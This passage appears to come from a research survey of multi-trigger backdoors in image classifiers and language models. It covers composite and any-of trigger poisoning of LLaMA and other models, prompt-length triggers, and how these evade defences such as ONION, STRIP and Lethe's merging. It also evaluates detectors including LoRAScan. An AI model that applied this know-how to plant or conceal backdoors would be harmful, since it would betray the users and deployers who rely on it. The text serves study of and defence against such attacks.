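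Reconstructive neuron pruning, which unlearns the ordinary task and then prunes neurons while restoring it, reduced A4O's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0% but left clean accuracy at 36.6%. When Vu and colleagues stacked the same triggers at full strength, this defence removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy at 93.7%. Weakening the triggers therefore did not preserve the backdoor on CIFAR-10, but it left the repaired model too inaccurate to be useful. On TinyImageNet, pruning reduced clean accuracy to 6.1%, and 65.9% of triggered images still received the target label.

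Vu and colleagues did not test UMD or MM-BD. A4O has a single target label, the case MM-BD handles best, and MM-BD does not depend on the form of the trigger. Faint triggers should, if anything, need large weights inside the network to overcome the evidence for the true class. But the correctly labelled images might keep the margin MM-BD measures small.

### Defences tested on several triggers

Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering*, built a defence specifically for models with many triggers. It works while the model runs and does not retrain it. Like spectral signatures, it looks for the directions in which activations vary most. It converts each input's activations along these directions into a short binary code, which six anomaly detectors score together. For suspicious inputs, it then weakens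 that part of the activations,

cleaned activations = z − γ·V Vᵀ z

where z is the vector of activations, the columns of V are the chosen directions and γ sets how much to remove.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested the defence on six networks with one to nine triggers and reported that attack success rates fell from nearly 100% to single digits. At the chosen threshold, the attack success rate was 1.9% and clean accuracy was 97.8%. They considered only all-to-one labels, the case in which Li and colleagues' detectors had already done well. They also described the defence as unaware of the triggers, although its calibration applies each selected trigger to clean images. If those images helped determine the directions, the defence had an advantage that a real owner would not have.

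They criticise Li and colleagues' combinations of unlearning and removal for becoming less effective at low poisoning rates. Li and colleagues published no results for those combinations at different rates, so the criticism needs separate evidence.

*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents TRIM, which looks for suspicious regions of an incoming image and checks whether altering them changes the prediction. It needs no access to the model's internals. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate from 97.2% to 3.3% for one trigger, from 91.6% to 3.5% for two, and from 88.2% to 2.0% for the distributed trigger from federated learning. It did worst on the input-aware trigger, where 16.3% of attacks still succeeded, because TRIM compares regions with stored examples of triggers and a pattern made for one image seldom matches them.

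This kind of test can also fail when an image contains two triggers. Under any-of activation, covering one trigger does not change the prediction because the other still works, so the covered region appears harmless. *Beyond Small Patches* acknowledges that TRIM may miss a weaker trigger beside a dominant one for this reason. All-of activation does not cause this problem, since covering any required part restores the true label.

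## 2023 to 2026: several triggers in language models

A language model responds to a text prompt, which gives attackers more kinds of trigger to choose from. The simplest is a fixed word or phrase. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also describes backdoors triggered by a topic, a writing style or a pair of subjects raised in the same conversation, all of which can appear in different words each time. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the prompt as a trigger, so the attacker does not have to insert any particular words.

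A backdoored chatbot might add an advertisement to its answers, refuse harmless requests or comply with dangerous ones. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label in turn, but a chatbot's output is open-ended, so the defender has no short list of labels to work through. The search itself is also harder, because gradient descent relies on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and words can't be changed by small amounts. Trying every phrase is impractical too, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token phrases.

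### One key in each part of the prompt

Many prompts have an instruction, which states the task, and an input, which is the text to work on. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) hid one trigger key, an ordinary word, in each part. They wanted the backdoor to activate only when both keys were in their proper places (all-of activation). The attacker controls the fine-tuning and publishes the resulting model.

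The training loss has three parts,

total loss = Σ ℓ(f(p), s) over the clean prompts + Σ ℓ(f(p₊), s₊) over prompts with both keys + Σ ℓ(f(p₋), s) over prompts with incomplete or misplaced keys

where p is a prompt, s its ordinary answer and s₊ the attacker's answer. The last sum does the same job as the correctly labelled images in Qi and colleagues' attacks. Huang and colleagues measured its effect on LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, by leaving out some or all of these examples. The task was to sort short messages into six emotions. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's label, in per cent, when prompts with both keys amounted to 10% of the training data.

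| Keys in the test prompt | No incomplete-key examples | Examples with one key only | Examples with one key and with misplaced keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in their proper places | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Instruction key alone | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Input key alone | 100.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Both in the instruction | 95.2 | 44.3 | 1.4 |
| Both in the input | 100.0 | 22.6 | 1.7 |
| Both, but swapped | 94.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

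Without the incomplete-key examples, the model learned to respond to the input key wherever it appeared and ignored the instruction key. Training on the full combination had produced a backdoor with a single trigger, rather than one that required both keys or responded to either. The same could have happened with Mengara's clap and noise.

Training examples with one key corrected this, but the backdoor still often activated when both keys were in the same part of the prompt. Adding misplaced keys to the training examples lowered all false activation rates to below 2%. A model without a backdoor also gives the target label by mistake in 2% to 3% of such cases, so the remaining false activations are no more than ordinary errors.

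### Results by model and poisoning rate

The next table gives results on the same task for three sizes of LLaMA, each trained with every kind of counterexample. False activation is the highest activation rate among seven tests with missing or misplaced keys. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Highest false activation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
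| LLaMA-7B | 1 | 28.1 | 16.7 | 93.2 |
| | 3 | 100.0 | 2.1 | 93.0 |
| | 5 | 98.3 | 0.7 | 93.6 |
| | 10 | 99.9 | 1.7 | 93.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1 | 70.0 | 24.4 | 93.8 |
| | 3 | 89.9 | 3.6 | 93.9 |
| | 5 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 93.2 |
| | 10 | 98.2 | 2.7 | 91.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 1 | 50.8 | 39.4 | 93.6 |
| | 3 | 96.5 | 2.9 | 94.0 |
| | 5 | 50.3 | 0.9 | 94.1 |
| | 10 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 93.7 |

The attack did not visibly reduce clean accuracy, which was 91.0% to 92.5% in models without a backdoor. Those models also had an "attack success rate" of about 16%, because Huang and colleagues included messages whose true label was already the target. The smallest model's rate of 28.1% is therefore a weak result.

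The poisoning rates count only the prompts with both keys, which are a small share of the data the attacker adds. There were as many counterexamples of each of the five kinds. At a rate of 3%, the attacker adds 480 prompts with both keys and about 2,400 counterexamples to a dataset of 16,000.

The attack also succeeded at least 99.6% of the time on four other models, with 6 to 7 billion parameters, at a poisoning rate of 10%. It worked on open-ended instructions too, where the model had to end its reply with a sentence containing the attacker's link. But at low poisoning rates, raising the rate sometimes made the attack less successful. For BLOOM-7B, the success rate fell from 94.5% to 76.7% when the poisoning rate rose from 3% to 5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model had overlearned the counterexamples and begun to treat the keys as a sign that it should answer normally.

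They also conclude that larger models need more poison. The evidence for this is thin, because LLaMA-30B did better than LLaMA-13B at 3% and then lost almost half of its success rate at 5%. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models grow. However, they tested a simple trigger. To learn a joint condition, a model must also learn from counterexamples, and the number of those might grow differently with model size.

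### Keys in text and images

Huang and colleagues also attacked models that answer questions about pictures. One key was a word in the question, and the other was a small coloured patch in the image. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time, and false activation stayed below 10%. With less poison, the word alone sometimes activated the backdoor in over 60% of cases, while the patch alone almost never did, apparently because the word was easier to learn.

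Huang and colleagues tested STRIP on one of these models by blending each picture with 100 clean ones and leaving the question unchanged. When STRIP was set to reject 10% of clean inputs, it caught fewer than 30% of triggered ones. They suggest that the question often determines the answer whatever the picture shows, so clean inputs also give stable answers. Because they blended only the pictures, the result is weak evidence of how well STRIP works on ordinary prompts.

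ONION, a defense for text, deletes words that make a prompt less fluent. It measures fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. In tests, ONION removed none of the instruction keys and 12.1% of the input keys. IMBERT, which removes words that receive unusually high attention inside the model, left the attack's success rate above 95%.

Huang and colleagues argue that spreading the keys across the prompt also makes them less conspicuous than putting both in one part. This holds if a detector checks each part separately, but the advantage mostly disappeared when they measured the whole prompt. On the emotion task, spread keys raised perplexity by 27.0, compared with 30.5 for two keys in the instruction and 22.3 for two in the input.

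### Similar triggers reinforce each other

An attacker who wants any one of several triggers to activate a backdoor does not need counterexamples. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted three two-word names as triggers in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The attacker supplied only data, with 150 poisoned examples for each trigger, or 3% of the dataset. The models then classified reviews and similar texts from tasks that were not in their training data.

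All three triggers worked in the same model. Each had a success rate between 88% and 99%, within two percentage points of its rate when planted alone. A name that had not been planted produced the target label about 20% of the time, through ordinary errors. Sivapiromrat and colleagues infer that the triggers occupy separate, non-conflicting regions inside the model. But all three led to the same label, so conflict was unlikely, and Li and colleagues' image triggers had coexisted just as well when they shared a label.

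Further experiments suggest that some triggers share a representation. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with related uses tend to have similar embeddings. Sivapiromrat and colleagues started with one name as a trigger and added other two-word triggers whose embeddings were close to the name's, moderately close or distant. They then tested the original name with other words inserted between its two words. The table gives the percentage success rates for LLaMA 3.2-3B.

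| Test | One trigger | Close triggers | Moderately close triggers | Distant triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole name | 86.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 88.2 |
| First word alone | 42.7 | 70.9 | 52.1 | 43.0 |
| Second word alone | 40.8 | 51.8 | 46.4 | 44.8 |
| One token between the words | 74.3 | 89.1 | 82.2 | 70.3 |
| Three tokens between | 45.1 | 87.2 | 73.4 | 48.7 |
| Twenty tokens between | 43.7 | 86.4 | 65.3 | 45.7 |

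The extra triggers hardly changed the success rate when the whole name appeared. They mattered when the name was incomplete or its two words were separated, and the effect depended on how similar the triggers were. With one trigger or several dissimilar ones, putting twenty tokens between the two words reduced the success rate to about that of a single word, but with similar triggers the rate barely changed. The model seems to have learned a loose pattern that covers many similar names instead of one exact phrase.

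This makes the backdoor easier to hide across a long text but also easier to set off by accident. If the first word of the trigger produces the attacker's label 71% of the time by itself, an ordinary user who mentions that first name may well notice something wrong.

### Removing the triggers by retraining part of the model

Sivapiromrat and colleagues then compared the poisoned model's parameters with those of a clean model. The largest differences were in the embeddings and the early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, changed less.

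To repair the model, they reset the chosen parts to their values before fine-tuning and retrained them on the same dataset without the poison.

| Parts retrained | Share of parameters | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.3% |
| Embeddings | 12.3% | 86.6% |
| Later feed-forward layers | 49.4% | 49.3% |
| Earlier feed-forward layers | 49.4% | 34.5% |
| All feed-forward layers | 65.8% | 26.8% |
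| Embeddings and all feed-forward layers | 78.1% | 23.0% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.6% |

Retraining the embeddings and feed-forward layers removed nearly all of the backdoor, given that ordinary errors account for about 20%. The model did not recover unless these layers were reset first. Selective retraining saves little, though, because it skips only about a fifth of the parameters, and a defender who has the original parameters and a clean copy of the dataset could fine-tune the whole model again. The tests covered classification with triggers that each work alone, not backdoors that require several keys.

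### A word and a minimum length

Wen and colleagues combined a content cue with prompt length. Length alone also worked as a trigger, with success rates above 96% on four recent models. In one model, the backdoor responded to the distances between tokens. When the researchers tripled the position numbers of a short text without changing its words, the backdoor activated every time.

The joint condition required a prompt to start with a cue and reach a minimum length. The training data paired prompts that met only one condition with normal answers, but the cue still began to activate the backdoor in short prompts. As with the word and the coloured patch, the more noticeable part of the trigger dominated. Adding more counterexamples close to the minimum length fixed this. Wen and colleagues report that short prompts with the cue then produced the backdoor behaviour at close to the rate of a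 clean model, while prompts with the cue that exceeded the minimum activated it reliably.

They tested defences only on backdoors whose sole trigger was prompt length. ONION's strictest setting reduced the attack success rate to 90.5% by shortening some prompts to below the limit. BAIT, a scanner that needs no access to a model's parameters, searches for outputs that the model is unusually likely to produce. It found no meaningful target in the backdoored models.

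STRIP's result depended on the prompt's original length. The backdoor activated at 90 tokens or more, and STRIP's blending added about 60. Blending therefore pushed prompts of 65 to 70 tokens past the threshold, and the entropy of the model's answers fell to 0.01, compared with 0.79 for a clean model. For prompts of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored and clean models had almost the same entropy. Wen and colleagues point out that a defender who knows about length triggers could test the same content at different lengths.

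### LoRAScan: spikes inside an adapter

Many users download an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that specialises a large model, and attach it to a model they trust. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, look for backdoors in the most common type, low-rank adapters. At each place where the adapter connects to the model, the layer's output becomes

y = W·h + (α/r)·B·A·h

where h is the incoming activation, W the model's own parameters and α/r a scaling factor. The small matrices A and B belong to the adapter. A compresses h to a few numbers, and B expands them again. LoRAScan monitors the compressed numbers, A·h, because the adapter's effect has not yet mixed with the rest of the model.

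For each token, the program measures the size of these numbers. If M is the largest size in the prompt and ā the average, the score for that connection is

s = M · log(1 + M/ā)

For a ten-token prompt, the score is 0.7 if every token has size 1 and 3.5 if every token has size 5. If one token has size 5 and the other nine have size 1, the score is 7.6. The score is therefore highest for a large response to a few tokens, which is what Obidov and colleagues expect from a trigger.

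The defender needs access to the adapter's parameters and activations, and 40 ordinary, unlabelled prompts. LoRAScan uses these prompts to find the 5% of connections whose scores vary least. For each new prompt, it standardises and averages the scores of those connections, and rejects the prompt if the average is about three standard deviations above normal. Detection was 98.5% with these connections, 81.2% with all connections, and 54.9% with a random 5%.

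Obidov and colleagues tested 75 backdoored adapters for five models, with equal numbers from five attacks: a single word, a topic or scenario, a phrase about the context of use, several any-of triggers in one adapter, and the composite all-of attack. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of clean ones. The paper reports only pooled results, not figures for each trigger type. But LoRAScan missed about 188 triggered prompts, and each attack had 2,495, so even if all the misses came from the composite attack, LoRAScan would still have caught about 92% of that attack's prompts.

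The table compares LoRAScan with three other detectors for each behaviour the backdoor caused. Ranges show the lowest and highest results, in per cent, among the five models.

| Detector | Caught: complying with harmful requests | Caught: negative remarks | Caught: refusing harmless requests | Clean prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | 95.0–100 | 95.1–100 | 97.4–100 | 92.7–99.8 |
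| ConfGuard | 9.1–39.4 | 0–21.0 | 100 | 18.1–93.6 |
| BEAT | 3.2–94.1 | 0.2–31.1 | 0–0.3 | 85.9–99.8 |
| ONION | 67.1 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 93.5–98.0 |

ConfGuard, a 2026 method by Zihan Wang and colleagues, monitors token probabilities as the model writes and reports a backdoor when they stay unusually high for several tokens in a row. It caught all of the backdoors that cause refusals but few of the others, possibly because refusals often use stock phrases. BEAT, from 2025, attaches the incoming prompt to a harmful question and checks whether the model still refuses. A backdoor that causes refusals would not change that result, so BEAT is unsuited to detecting it.

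These figures come from the developers of a competing detector and again combine results for any-of and all-of triggers. ONION did much better here than in Huang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the benchmark's trigger words were easier to spot.

LoRAScan has not been tested against an attacker who trains the adapter to avoid spikes, which Obidov and colleagues mention as a possible countermeasure. A trigger based on length would also be hard to detect, because it need not produce a large response to any one token. Every adapter in the tests had a backdoor, so LoRAScan might reject a different share of clean prompts when the adapter is harmless.

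### Lethe: diluting the backdoor

LoRAScan blocks the prompts that would activate the backdoor, while Lethe tries to remove the backdoor itself. Chen and colleagues designed Lethe for a customer who has paid another company to fine-tune a model. The customer has the original model, the returned model's parameters and some clean training data, but not enough computing power to redo all the fine-tuning.

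Lethe fine-tunes a second copy of the original model on 10% of the clean data, using a low-rank adapter to save work. It then merges this copy with the suspect model. In the simplest version,

merged parameters = t·θ_clean + (1 − t)·θ_suspect

where t sets the share of the clean copy. By default, Lethe follows a curved path between the two sets of parameters instead of a straight line. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a trigger.

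The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, before and after the repair. The first two rows are for classifying film reviews and the others are for conversation.

| Trigger | GPT2-XL | Llama-2 | DeepSeek-R1 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 98.4 → 0.0 | 100 → 1.6 | 100 → 1.3 |
| Composite, all keys required | 100 → 3.6 | 100 → 6.6 | 100 → 3.3 |
| A topic | 28.0 → 0.0 | 43.0 → 3.0 | 55.0 → 4.0 |
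| Subjects spread over a conversation | 65.0 → 9.5 | 38.0 → 8.0 | 75.0 → 16.0 |

On the composite attack, clean accuracy changed by −1.6 to +2.5 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning was much less effective, leaving the attack's success rate at 100% on GPT2-XL and Llama-2 and 88.0% on DeepSeek-R1.

Nearly all of Lethe's effect comes from merging. In a separate test on the emotion task with Llama-2, the composite attack's success rate was 98.2% with definitions alone, 12.9% with merging alone, and 3.1% with both. None of the eight attacks in the comparison uses several independent triggers, since Chen and colleagues use "multi-trigger" to mean that all the triggers must appear together. Lethe does not search for a trigger, so it might work equally well when any one of several is enough, but this has not been tested.

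An attacker who knows about the merging can prepare for it by subtracting a clean model from the backdoored one. When this was tested on five models, the composite attack still succeeded between 8.6% and 15.3% of the time after repair. That is several times the success rate without this preparation on the three models in the main comparison.
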